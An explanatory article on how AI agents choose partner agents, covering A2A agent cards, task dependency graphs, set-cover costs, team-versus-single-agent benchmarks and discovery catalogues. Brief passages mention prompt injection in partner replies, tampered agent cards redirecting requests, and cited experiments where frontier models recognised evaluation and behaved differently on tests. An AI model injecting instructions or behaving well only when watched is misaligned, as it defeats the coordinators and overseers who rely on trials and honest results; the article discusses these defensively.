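# How AI agents select partner agents for subtasks

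## What it means for one AI agent to pick another

Partner selection is how one AI agent finds another to do part of its task. It comes up whenever the task needs a data source, program or skill that the agent doesn't have. Computer scientists worked on versions of the problem decades before language models existed. Today's candidate agents are harder to judge than the older ones because they have open-ended skills and are built by many companies.

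### Agents, tools and why one agent may fall short

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot check a river gauge or run a program, so developers connect it to tools. A tool is a program or data source that the model can call, such as a database or a code runner. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections, every tool has a unique name and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of its format. The model reads the list of tools and decides when to call one.

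An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result, and picks the next step until it finishes or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs the process. It calls a system a workflow if a developer's code fixes the path in advance.

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 agent products and required a combination of four properties instead of choosing an existing definition. Each product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into smaller ones, be able to change things in its environment, and cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks. The requirement for handling a broad goal was fairly easy to meet. A product had to accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions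 and reliably make three tool calls on its own.

Microsoft's developer documentation gives two reasons not to give one agent every tool: models choose well among a handful of clearly described tools and worse among dozens, and a model whose instructions cover travel, expenses and calendars has too many roles to handle. It gives no figures for either effect. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, adds that a model can only take in so much text at once, that separate teams want to maintain separate parts, and that several agents can work in parallel. But it also cautions that a single agent with the right tools can often do about as well, so having too many tools is at best a partial argument for adding a second agent.

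A better argument for using another agent is that someone else may own the information and tools a task needs. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that needs ingredients urgently and asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. The manager's agent can read the restaurant's own inventory through a tool. The suppliers' agents may draw on private information and internal tools that the restaurant never sees, and a better model on the restaurant's side would not give it access to them.

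### The supplier example

Suppose that a company asks its assistant whether to keep a Brazilian supplier whose plant stands near a river. A useful answer needs four pieces of work:

- flood records for the site
- a translation of the supplier's filings, which are in Portuguese
- a debt calculation from the translated filings
- a written recommendation

The assistant can only write text, with no flood database or way to run calculations, so it can write the recommendation but must find help with the rest. Whether it needs help with translation is arguable, since a language model can often translate a Portuguese document into passable English. Here the debt figure depends on the translation, so the example assumes that the assistant looks for a specialist.

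The assistant is the coordinator, the agent that divides a task and picks partners. Papers also call the coordinator an orchestrator, host, manager, client or delegator. A partner is an agent that takes a subtask from a coordinator, and a subtask is a part of the task with its own input and result. The assistant has no tools of its own, so it would only barely qualify as an agent under Anthropic's definition, because it can send work to other agents and act on what they return.

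### Calling a tool and delegating to an agent

If the assistant had a flood database as a tool, it would send the plant's coordinates and a range of years and get back a table. The same request tomorrow would return the same table unless someone had added data. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* uses this kind of behaviour to distinguish tools from agents. (A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, is an open standard by which agents describe themselves and exchange tasks.) Tools take structured inputs, act predictably and often finish in one request and one reply. Agents reason, plan and keep track of longer exchanges, and are less predictable. In the page's example, a mechanic agent at a car repair shop calls a diagnostic scanner with a vehicle number, then asks a parts supplier's agent what is in stock, an exchange that may end in an order.

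A flood-records agent would take the request in plain language and decide for itself how to meet it. It might ask whether the company is concerned about the plant alone or also about the access road, and it might have to choose between a government archive and satellite images. A2A supports this by letting a task stay open for a long time, with progress reports and pauses while the partner waits for more information or authorisation. In Jones and Blount's restaurant example, the supplier's agent suggests a substitute when an ingredient is out of stock, which a price-lookup tool would not do.

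The A2A protocol assumes that the partner is opaque to the coordinator, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for people who build such systems (Ghumare, 2026). The coordinator gets a description of the partner, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, such as "working" or "completed", but it does not see the partner's tools, memory, model or plan.

The selecting agent also cannot assume that its partner will do the work alone. The flood agent may pass the job to a mapping agent, which may pass part of it to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, discusses chains in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A has an agreement with B but none with C, and B may have commercial reasons not to reveal who C is. Small misunderstandings can also grow along the chain if each agent passes on a plausible-looking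 request without questioning it. "Flood records for the site" could become "flood records for the municipality" at the second step, and the reply would still look competent.

A partner may also change without notice. *Learning to Recommend Multi-Agent Subgraphs from Calling Trees* (2026) describes marketplaces in which independent developers update their agents on their own schedules. An A2A coordinator never sees the model behind a partner, so the owner could replace the model while the agent's name and description stay the same. Tools change too, but a change to a database query tends to show up as an error or a missing column, while a change of model may show up only as slightly worse judgement.

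In code, the line between tools and agents is less clear. Microsoft shows developers how to wrap one agent so that another can call it like any ordinary function, such as a weather lookup. Jones and Blount accept that an agent's simpler skills could be offered as MCP tools, but hold that the boundary depends on the interaction rather than on the code at the other end. Wrapping an agent makes it easier to call but doesn't make its behavior more predictable.

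### Where partners come from

How much the coordinator knows about a partner depends mostly on how the partner came to be available.

A built-in partner is one that the developer set up together with the coordinator, so the coordinator doesn't choose among agents unknown to the developer. The developer knows the partner's instructions, tools and model, and can test the two agents together before release. At run time, the coordinator usually receives only the partner's name, a short description and a list of inputs. Microsoft warns that a vague description may lead the coordinator to call the wrong partner or skip the right one. The partner receives only what the coordinator sends, and returns only its final text.

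Choosing an agent is a different problem when the candidates come from several providers. *VISAGENT* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated service platform, treats the choice as service discovery, because the platform must pick an agent for a request before that agent has begun to reason about it. The candidates' skills partly overlap, and their interfaces differ.

A vetted pool is a set of candidate agents that an operator has checked and approved. An IT department might keep one for the assistants its staff use. The coordinator then has confirmation that the operator approved each candidate, and perhaps for what purpose. But it may never have worked with any of them, and the approval may be older than the candidate's current version.

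An open pool is a set of candidate agents that anyone can join without vetting. The coordinator has the description that each agent's owner wrote, plus whatever it can find out for itself. The description is a weak guide. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT store and Google Cloud Marketplace, and ran many of them on tasks. They report that agents with similar descriptions can perform differently, and that agents with quite different descriptions can perform equally well. Earlier test sets were too small to show much of this difficulty. The two that they compare with their own held 16 and 127 agents. About a fifth of the 9,759 agents had no interface through which a program could run them. These platforms are storefronts run by companies, so they only approximate a pool that anyone can join, and a truly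 open pool might well be messier.

The A2A standard allows all of these arrangements. According to Jones and Blount, an organisation can enter a partner's address directly, keep an internal registry (a searchable list of agents) or use a public catalogue. Tomašev and colleagues sort the options by how well an agent knows its partner instead of where the partner comes from. In their account, an agent can do the task itself, delegate to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, delegate to an agent it has come to trust, or try one it has never worked with. Unlike the division into pools, this scheme shows that an agent from an open pool can become familiar. After twenty good translations, the coordinator may know more about that agent than about an approved one it has never used.

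Open pools also appear to be the least established of these arrangements in commercial products. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of their 30 products and A2A support in 6. All six were enterprise platforms, where an administrator can usually control which agents take part. Their index left out specialised agents and development frameworks, so it may understate the activity. Ghumare reports that A2A version 1.0 froze in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. However, an organisation can support A2A without letting its agents select unknown partners, so this count is weak evidence of how often they do.

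### From request to record

Selection in the narrow sense is one step in a longer sequence, and it depends heavily on the steps around it.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | The user's request and a list of what the coordinator can do itself | Subtasks, each with an input, an expected result and a place in the order |
| Search | One subtask and a set of agent descriptions | A shortlist: the few candidates worth a closer look |
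| Test | The shortlist and a probe, which is a small trial task | Evidence of how each candidate performs |
| Choose | The shortlist, the test results, prices, speed and past records | One partner, perhaps with a reserve |
| Delegate | The subtask, the data it needs, permissions and a deadline | A result, a failure or a question back |
| Check | The result and the standard it has to meet | Acceptance, or a reason to try again |
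| Remember | The verdict, the cost and the time taken | An updated record for the next search and the next choice |

Who does this work depends on where the partners come from. For built-in partners, the developer searches and tests before the system runs, so the coordinator starts with partners already chosen. In a vetted pool, the operator does some of the testing. In an open pool, the coordinator, or services it has some reason to trust, must carry out all seven stages.

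In practice, the order is less strict than a table suggests. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, the coordinator drafts several ways of dividing the task, matches each draft to the available agents, and collects estimates of success, cost and time before choosing one. If a check fails, the coordinator can try another candidate or divide the task again. Agents submit bids, and the coordinator verifies their skills through digital certificates. Wu and colleagues instead run candidates on tasks and examine the output, which costs more but relies less on other parties' claims.

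Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents skip the whole procedure for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, which fall below a "complexity floor", because negotiating and checking would take more effort than the task is worth. If the company wanted only a one-line summary of its supplier's address history, the assistant should probably write it itself.

### Can it do the work, and is it safe to let it try?

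From the search stage onwards, an agent choosing a partner has to consider both whether the partner can do the work and whether it is safe to let it try. Tomašev and colleagues include both questions in their definition of trust, which is the delegator's degree of belief that a partner can carry out a task in line with the task's explicit constraints and implicit intent. The two questions are worth keeping separate because a candidate can pass on one and fail on the other.

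The translation agent might translate the filings perfectly while its owner keeps a log of every request. The filings may be public, but the company's review of this supplier is not, and the owner could sell that information. The flood agent might have a scrupulous owner but return records for the wrong stretch of river. If the coordinator notices the wrong records, it can try again, but it can't make the review secret again after the information has been sold.

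Tomašev and colleagues point out that a subtask which needs a lot of background exposes more private material to the partner, while one that needs little can go to a less trusted agent. A request for flood records can consist of a location and some dates, while a partner that helped with the recommendation would need to see nearly everything. The partner can also put the coordinator at risk, since the coordinator reads whatever the partner sends back, and that text may contain prompt injection, wording that a model takes as an instruction.

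When a result is bad, the coordinator often cannot tell whether it misjudged the partner's competence or its honesty, since an incompetent partner and a dishonest one can return the same false debt figure. Tomašev and colleagues say that delegation between AI agents is currently too opaque to separate the two. Trial tasks help more with judging competence than safety. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models recognised that they were being evaluated, or behaved differently on tests than elsewhere. Those experiments took place in controlled settings, and an ordinary translation agent is unlikely to be scheming, but its owner has a commercial reason to make it behave well on anything that looks like a trial.

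## Dividing a task among agents with different tools

A coordinator has to decide what to ask for before it can look for a partner. For the supplier question, the company's assistant already has four pieces of work, but it still has to work out which pieces depend on others and whether some should go to the same partner.

### The task as a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows each subtask of a task as a point, with an arrow from one subtask to another if the second can't start without the first's result. The arrows can't form a loop, because subtasks that waited for each other would never start. Choosing partner agents also requires a list of the tools each subtask needs.

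| Subtask | Tools it needs | Results it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Flood records | Flood database | None |
| Translation | Portuguese translator | None |
| Debt calculation | Code runner | Translation |
| Recommendation | None | Flood records and debt calculation |

This graph has two branches that meet at the recommendation. One is the flood records search, and the other is the translation followed by the debt calculation. Partners can work on both branches at once, so the finishing time depends on the slower one. If the flood search takes 4 minutes and the translation and calculation take 9, a faster flood agent wouldn't produce the answer any sooner.

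In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw the graph in more detail, with a point for every step an agent takes. They define a step as dependent on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's history would lower the expected value of the agent's next action by more than a set threshold. They then look for bridge edges, arrows whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected pieces. A bridge edge is a good place to divide the work because only one result has to cross it.

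In the supplier graph, every arrow is a bridge. If the recommendation also has to quote the filings, the graph gains an arrow from the translation to the recommendation. Removing the arrow between the translation and the debt calculation then no longer splits the graph, because the two are still connected through the recommendation. The only bridge left is the arrow from the flood records, so by this test the assistant should send the flood search to a partner and keep the other three subtasks together.

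Yuan and colleagues also prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the total amount of text that the agents reread. An agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. Over ten steps of equal length, a single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 9 = 45 units. Two agents with five steps each reread 10 units apiece, and the second also rereads one result from the first at each of its five steps, which brings the total to 25. The proof assumes that the coordinator knows all the steps in advance, which it never does. In practice, most of the saving disappeared. On a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their system read 185 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the single agent read 189 million.

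### Covering the subtasks at least cost

With the graph in hand, choosing partners becomes a problem that one can state exactly. Let *T* be the set of subtasks to hand out. For each candidate *a*, let *D(a)* be the subtasks for which *a* has every necessary tool, and let *c(a)* be the cost of engaging it. The coordinator wants the set of partners *S* that

- makes the sum of *c(a)* over all partners in *S* as small as possible, while
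- every subtask in *T* belongs to *D(a)* for at least one partner *a* in *S*.

Computer scientists call this the weighted set cover problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Choosing partners is difficult because each additional one adds expenses, such as those of explaining the job and setting up access. If the coordinator paid only per subtask, it could choose the cheapest capable agent for each one. But with these added expenses, giving several subtasks to one agent can be cheaper overall, even if that agent charges more for each.

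Trying every possible team of agents works only for small pools. Twenty candidates can form about a million teams, and forty can form about a trillion. For the 9,759 agents that Wu and colleagues collected, the number of possible teams has more than 2,900 digits.

Choosing a team is manageable when a task has few subtasks. With three subtasks, an agent can cover only seven different combinations of them, so the coordinator can keep only the cheapest agent for each combination and check the 127 possible teams. This shortcut stops working well when agents with the same tools differ in quality, or when some pairs work together better than others, because the coordinator can no longer decide which agents to drop by price alone. It is also impractical for long tasks, since thirty subtasks have more than a billion combinations.

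The usual workaround is a greedy method, which repeatedly engages the candidate with the lowest cost per subtask still uncovered. Suppose the translator and the flood agent charge $2 each, the calculator agent charges $3, and another agent does both the translation and the calculation for $4.50. The greedy method selects the translator and the flood agent, then the calculator, for a total of $7. The flood agent and the combined agent would cover all three subtasks for $6.50. The greedy total is higher because the method selects the translator without accounting for the cost of the calculation. For *n* subtasks, however, the greedy cost is never more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the lowest possible cost, which is about 1.83 times for three subtasks and 5.2 times for a hundred.

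### Coalitions of agents

In the 1990s, researchers studied a version of this problem in which a task may need several agents at once and no coordinator assigns them. The agents form groups, or coalitions, and each coalition takes on a task. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) gives algorithms for forming these coalitions. It starts with the case where each agent may join only one coalition, then allows coalitions to overlap, adds tasks that must be done in a certain order, and discusses an open system whose membership changes.

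An earlier conference paper, *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1996), explains that an agent's abilities may go to waste if it can join only one coalition. For example, a translator that finished the filings early could not help with another supplier until its coalition dissolved.

The algorithms are any-time, so the agents can stop them early and still have a usable arrangement, which improves the longer the algorithms run. They also have low ratio bounds, meaning that the result is never worse than the best possible one by more than a known factor, much like the limit on the greedy method. Shehory and Kraus proved these properties and supported them with simulations and a working agent system. Some approximation is hard to avoid because a hundred agents can form about 10^30 different coalitions. Limiting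 coalitions to three members reduces that number to 166,750.

How much of this applies to language-model agents depends on the pool. The 1996 algorithms assume that agents work together on a shared problem and that a larger group isn't always better. The second assumption fits today's agents well. The first fits a built-in team and perhaps a vetted pool, but the owner of an agent in an open pool mostly wants it to get the work. The guarantees also assume that each agent's abilities are described accurately. If *D(a)* is based on an inflated description, the algorithm may choose a team that can't do the job.

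### What a hand-off costs

Engaging a partner takes time and effort, including the hand-off: explaining the subtask, sending the data, waiting, and reading what comes back. Suppose a translator needs 2 minutes for the filings and a calculator agent needs 3 minutes for the debt figure, and each is right 95% of the time, while a single agent with both tools needs 6 minutes and gets the whole task right 92% of the time.

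| | Translator and calculator | One agent with both tools |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Hand-offs | 2 | 1 |
| Total at 2 minutes per hand-off | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Total at half a minute per hand-off | 6 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Chance that the debt figure is right | 90.25% | 92% |

If a hand-off takes *h* minutes, the pair needs 5 + 2*h* minutes and the single agent needs 6 + *h*, so they take the same time when each hand-off takes one minute.

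Faster hand-offs don't improve accuracy. If the two specialists make their mistakes independently, both are right 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, and each would have to reach about 96% for the pair to match the single agent. At half a minute per hand-off, the pair is 30 seconds faster than the single agent but 1.75 percentage points less accurate, which is a bad trade for a decision about keeping a supplier. The trade would be better if the assistant could recognise every wrong figure and start again, because the pair would then need 6.6 minutes on average per correct answer and the single agent 7.1, but a wrong debt figure usually looks just like a right one.

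The flood records, by contrast, can go to a separate agent because only the recommendation has to wait for them. If the flood search takes 4 minutes and each hand-off takes 2, a flood agent would finish after 6 minutes, while the agent with the other two tools was still working. The assistant would have everything after 8 minutes, compared with 12 if one agent did all three jobs in a row.

### When a team does better than one agent

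*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of teams with single agents. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. Some teams had a coordinator, some let the members talk to each other, some had both, and some just pasted together the members' separate answers. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

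| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, worst to best kind |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Finance-Agent (an entry-level analyst's work) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
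| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

Using a team instead of a single agent changed the score by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On the finance tasks, a coordinator could assign regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations to separate agents, then combine their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and covered each in little depth. In PlanCraft, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team split this task into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, with one agent for each, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

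Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The results in the table fit this estimate only loosely. Above 45%, performance fell with every kind of team on two benchmarks and stayed about level on one, but below 45% it improved by much only on the finance tasks. There were only six benchmarks, the two on software and command-line work used just 20 tasks each, and finance differs from Minecraft in many ways besides the single agent's score. The structure of the task seems to be a better predictor of whether a team will help. The overhead of coordination is clearer, since teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

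Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with newer models. They compared a single agent with four team methods, including their own system, SAIGE, which starts a new agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single agent scored 76.7 on command-line tasks, SAIGE scored 75.5, and the other team methods scored between 67.5 and 71.5. On everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6, SAIGE 71.8, and one of the other methods 65.9. In the failures they read, agents in teams often got stuck waiting for each other on tightly connected work, while single agents on looser work more often stopped early because they had lost track of what remained.

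Adding agents helped only up to a point. SAIGE did best with a limit of four agents, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this follows from the tasks, since the everyday ones had 2.82 bridge edges on average and so split into three or four pieces. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient team size for building applications at around eight, but that is the size at which each agent used the fewest tokens. Total token use kept rising with every agent added, and low token use per agent doesn't show that the application was any good.

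Some of the reported advantage of teams comes from extra computing. Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while it reasons. The systems answered questions that require several linked facts, working from text alone, without tools. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, a pair of debaters, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single agent and the best team shrank to 0.3 points. At 100 tokens, the debaters led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither system could reason usefully within that limit.

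They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass along. If the messages are made from *C* alone, then the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives

*I(Y; C)* ≥ *I(Y; M)*,

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*.

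Real models don't read text perfectly, so a team can sometimes outperform a single agent. Tran and Kiela corrupted the text to see when this would happen. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same subject didn't put the team ahead.

The inequality applies only if the messages come from *C* alone, which is the condition that matters for partner selection. The flood agent's message is therefore exempt, because it comes from a database the assistant can't read. If the assistant gives its own notes to another agent and asks it to think the problem through again, the inequality applies.

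*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) also examines when a task needs separate agents. Li rewrote each member of small agent teams as a skill, a set of instructions that a single agent can select and follow. On three benchmarks, with the model GPT-4o-mini, the merged agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics, rose from 84% to 88% on questions that require linking facts, and stayed at 100% on programming, where the test checked only whether the code had valid syntax. According to Li, a team can be merged this way only if its members can take turns, share one history and run on the same model. A partner that has private data, or abilities that the coordinator's model lacks, therefore cannot be merged.

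Merging also has a limit, because a single agent picks the right skill less reliably when it has too many to choose from. Li had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick the right skill from libraries of different sizes. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similarity between skills caused much of the drop. With 20 clearly distinct skills, the models made no mistakes, and adding one lookalike for every skill cut accuracy by 7 to 30%. These results support Microsoft's warning about giving one agent too many tools, but the library was artificial and the models are now old. Newer models may handle larger libraries.

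All four of these comparisons gave the single agent access to everything the team had, so they measure only the benefit of dividing the work, which is often little or none. The assistant still has to delegate work that it has no tools for. For other work, the evidence favours using as few partners as will cover it, unless the parts are independent enough to run in parallel.

### Letting the available partners shape the plan

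If the assistant settles its list of subtasks before looking for agents, it might divide the task too finely. Searching for one agent per subtask, it will find a translator and a calculator, but probably not the single agent that reads Portuguese accounts and returns debt ratios. It can just as easily make a subtask too broad. If it asks for one agent with flood records going back to 1980, when one archive starts in 2000 and another ends there, the search fails even though two partners could have covered the period together.

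The coordinator can avoid both problems by drafting several divisions and comparing them against the available agents, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. But it can't draft every division, because there are five ways to group three pieces of outside work and 115,975 ways to group ten. It takes less work to divide the task finely, search for agents, and then merge neighbouring pieces wherever one candidate covers them. Merging is easier than splitting because a candidate's description may already mention both pieces, whereas to split a subtask the coordinator has to think of the pieces itself. The coordinator has to count the overhead of each hand-off from the start, or it may end up with a separate partner for every piece, which is how the Minecraft teams went wrong.

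Captain Agent, a system from 2024, already assembled a team for each step of a task when it reached that step. It is less clear how much this flexibility helps. Yuan and colleagues tested a version of SAIGE that fixed its dependency graph before starting. On the everyday tasks with up to four agents, it scored 68.9, against 71.8 for the version that adjusted as it went. They argue that a fixed plan works badly as the team grows, but with up to six agents both versions lost about 8 points. On research reports, the two versions scored within a point of each other at every team size. The agents also all ran on the same model, so the test couldn't show what happens when a plan requires a partner that doesn't exist. None of these experiments measures that risk, which is the bigger one in an open pool.

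Omitting a single dependency from the plan can do more harm than dividing the task slightly inefficiently. In one of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a team had to build a version of the video game Doom that would run on a simulated processor. The plan didn't mention that the build depended on the simulator's memory layout. The building agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, the testing agent kept asking for another build, and neither had the information to break the cycle.

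The supplier task could go wrong in the same way if the assistant asked for a translation of only the balance sheet and the debt calculation depended on a footnote about leases. The assistant can reduce this risk by waiting to choose a calculator until it has read the filings. It can commission the flood search and the translation immediately because they don't depend on other subtasks. The filings may state the debt ratio, in which case the assistant doesn't need a calculator.

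## How agents advertise themselves and how a shortlist is drawn up

Once the company's assistant has determined that it needs flood records, a translation and a debt calculation, it has to find agents that offer them. It can do this only if owners publish descriptions of what their agents do and the assistant can search those descriptions.

Researchers in the 1990s called services that connect requesters with providers middle agents. *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (Decker, Sycara and Williamson, 1997) compared them by who can see the requester's needs and the provider's offers. A matchmaker collects advertisements from providers, and the requester picks one and contacts it directly. A blackboard collects requests, and providers look through them for work. A broker collects both and passes requests and answers between requesters and providers, so they need no direct contact. Brokered systems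 were more vulnerable to certain failures, since nothing gets through if the broker stops, but they adapted faster to agents joining and leaving.

For the supplier review, blackboards, brokers and matchmakers differ mainly in who finds out about it. If the assistant posts on a blackboard that it wants flood records for the plant, every agent that reads the board learns that someone is checking the site. A broker can hide the company's name from the flood agent, but the broker's operator can see the request and the answer. With a matchmaker, only the chosen flood agent gets the request, though the matchmaker's operator can see the search. A2A and the search standard described below follow the matchmaker pattern.

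### What an Agent Card contains

Under A2A, an agent advertises itself with an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that its owner writes. In version 1.0, the card has 14 main fields, eight of them required. The table follows the definitions in Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, and adds example entries for an imaginary flood-records agent.

| Field | Compulsory | What it holds | Example |
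|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | A readable name | River Archive |
| description | Yes | What the agent is for | "Finds historical flood records for sites in South America" |
| version | Yes | The agent's own version number | 2.3.0 |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | Addresses for reaching the agent, in order of preference, each with its message format and A2A version | One address, for A2A 1.0 |
| capabilities | Yes | Which optional A2A features work, such as live progress reports | Progress reports |
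| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Yes | File formats that the agent accepts and returns | Text in, data table out |
| skills | Yes | The jobs that the agent offers | "Flood history by coordinates" |
| provider | No | The organisation behind the agent, and its website | A data company |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | No | How a client has to log in | An access key |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures over the card | One signature |
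| documentationUrl, iconUrl | No | Links to a manual and a logo | None |

The skills matter most for search. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and a set of keywords. The owner can also add example requests or file formats that apply only to that skill. The definition describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", and the owner decides what counts as likely.

The agent card has no standard field for price, speed, error rate or the model behind the agent. An owner can mention these in the description or define an extension for them, but a coordinator can't count on finding them. The provider field is optional, so a card can be anonymous. The owner also sets the version number and may leave it unchanged after switching models.

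A public card may also be incomplete. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent offer a fuller card, with extra skills, to clients that have logged in. A search service that indexes only public cards will miss those skills.

The card's standard location is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain. The file had a different name until July 2025, according to Ghumare, and before version 1.0 it held a single address instead of an ordered list. The JavaScript toolkit for version 1.0 came out in July 2026, four months after the specification froze, so old and new cards exist side by side. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 close to release.

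A coordinator can use a fixed path only if it already has the agent's domain. Otherwise it needs a registry. In 2025 the A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* guide left a standard way to query registries to future work, and Rijo reports that the specification still doesn't define one.

### What a signature proves

A coordinator relies on an agent's card to know where to send its data, even though it has no reason yet to trust the agent. An attacker who altered the card in transit or replaced it could redirect the coordinator's requests to a different machine. The AG2 agent framework's guide *Card Signing* adds that the attacker could remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

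A2A's protection is a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one.

1. The owner leaves out the signatures field and certain default values, then writes the rest of the card in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spare spaces.
2. The owner computes a signature from that text with the private key and attaches it to the card.
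3. The coordinator obtains the public key, puts the card it received into the same standard form, and checks that the signature fits.

Changing one character of the description makes the signature check fail. The standard form is necessary because two programs may write the same card's fields in different orders, and the check would otherwise fail on an unaltered card.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but the coordinator still has to find out whose key it is. A signature can include a link to the public key, so an impostor could write a false card, sign it with their own key, link to the matching public key and pass the check. The A2A specification lets coordinators keep their own store of trusted keys for known providers. This prevents such impersonation but doesn't help with an agent from an open pool that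 the coordinator has never come across.

The signature also doesn't show that the card is true. If River Archive's owner claims records back to 1980 and they start in 2000, the signed card is authentic but wrong. At most, the signature makes it harder for the owner to deny having made the claim. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes signed cards as a feature for verifying identity, which is about right. Owners can also publish unsigned cards, and the specification only recommends that coordinators check a card's signature before trusting the card.

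### Searching catalogues across the web

The IETF Internet-Draft *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) distinguishes discovery before a task, such as reading a fixed file at startup, from discovery during a task, when an agent finds that it needs something and queries a source about it. The supplier review requires discovery during the task, because nobody knew in advance that the assistant would need Brazilian flood records.

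Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is an open specification for that kind of search, and it covers tools and other callable services as well as agents. Google announced it with industry partners in June 2026. The latest version, 0.91, dates from 26 August 2026 and is still a proposal. In *ARD Specification*, Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) compare ARD to how search engines find web pages. They write that users and developers now mostly install or hard-code each agent in advance, and that most models choose among tools by reading every description, which won't work with thousands or millions of agents.

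It works in four steps:

1. A publisher puts a catalogue, a file called `ai-catalog.json`, on its own domain. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* explains that each entry has a unique identifier, a display name and a media type, which shows whether the entry is, for example, an A2A agent or an MCP server.
2. Registries collect catalogues from many domains and index them.
3. The coordinator sends a search to a registry and gets matching entries back. Registries can form a network, so one search can lead to entries held elsewhere.
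4. The coordinator checks who published an entry, then connects to the agent directly through the agent's own protocol, such as A2A. ARD has no further role.

A registry can rank entries on information that would take up too much of a model's prompt. Bu and colleagues mention typical queries, the publisher's identity, compliance details and usage patterns. Usage patterns may be the most useful of these to a coordinator, because they needn't come from the agent's owner.

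Version 0.91 also lets an entry use terms from several published vocabularies. A group of hydrologists could define a term for the first year of a flood archive, and agents could adopt it without any change to ARD. Registries keep terms they don't recognise but can't search by them, so the new term would be of little use until registries supported it.

Publisher verification starts with the domain, because the catalogue sits on the publisher's own site and an outsider can't add an entry without breaking in. ARD also has a trust manifest, which Google describes as a cryptographic layer for proving that an agent is authentic and for meeting compliance standards such as HIPAA, the American law on health data. Like a signed card, these checks establish who the publisher is, but anyone can register a domain and put a catalogue on it, so a verified publisher may still be a stranger.

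A company can restrict the search to publishers it knows, which brings an open pool of agents closer to a vetted one. Google sells an Agent Registry that companies can use for this. It gives each agent a unique name, limits which outside services a company's agents may contact, and holds specifications at a fixed version.

### How many agents have a public card

The A2A Protocol's announcement *A New Chapter for A2A* (August 2026) reports that A2A has at least 150 supporting organisations and built-in support from Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft, and that companies use it in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. These are the project's own claims, and they don't include a count of public cards.

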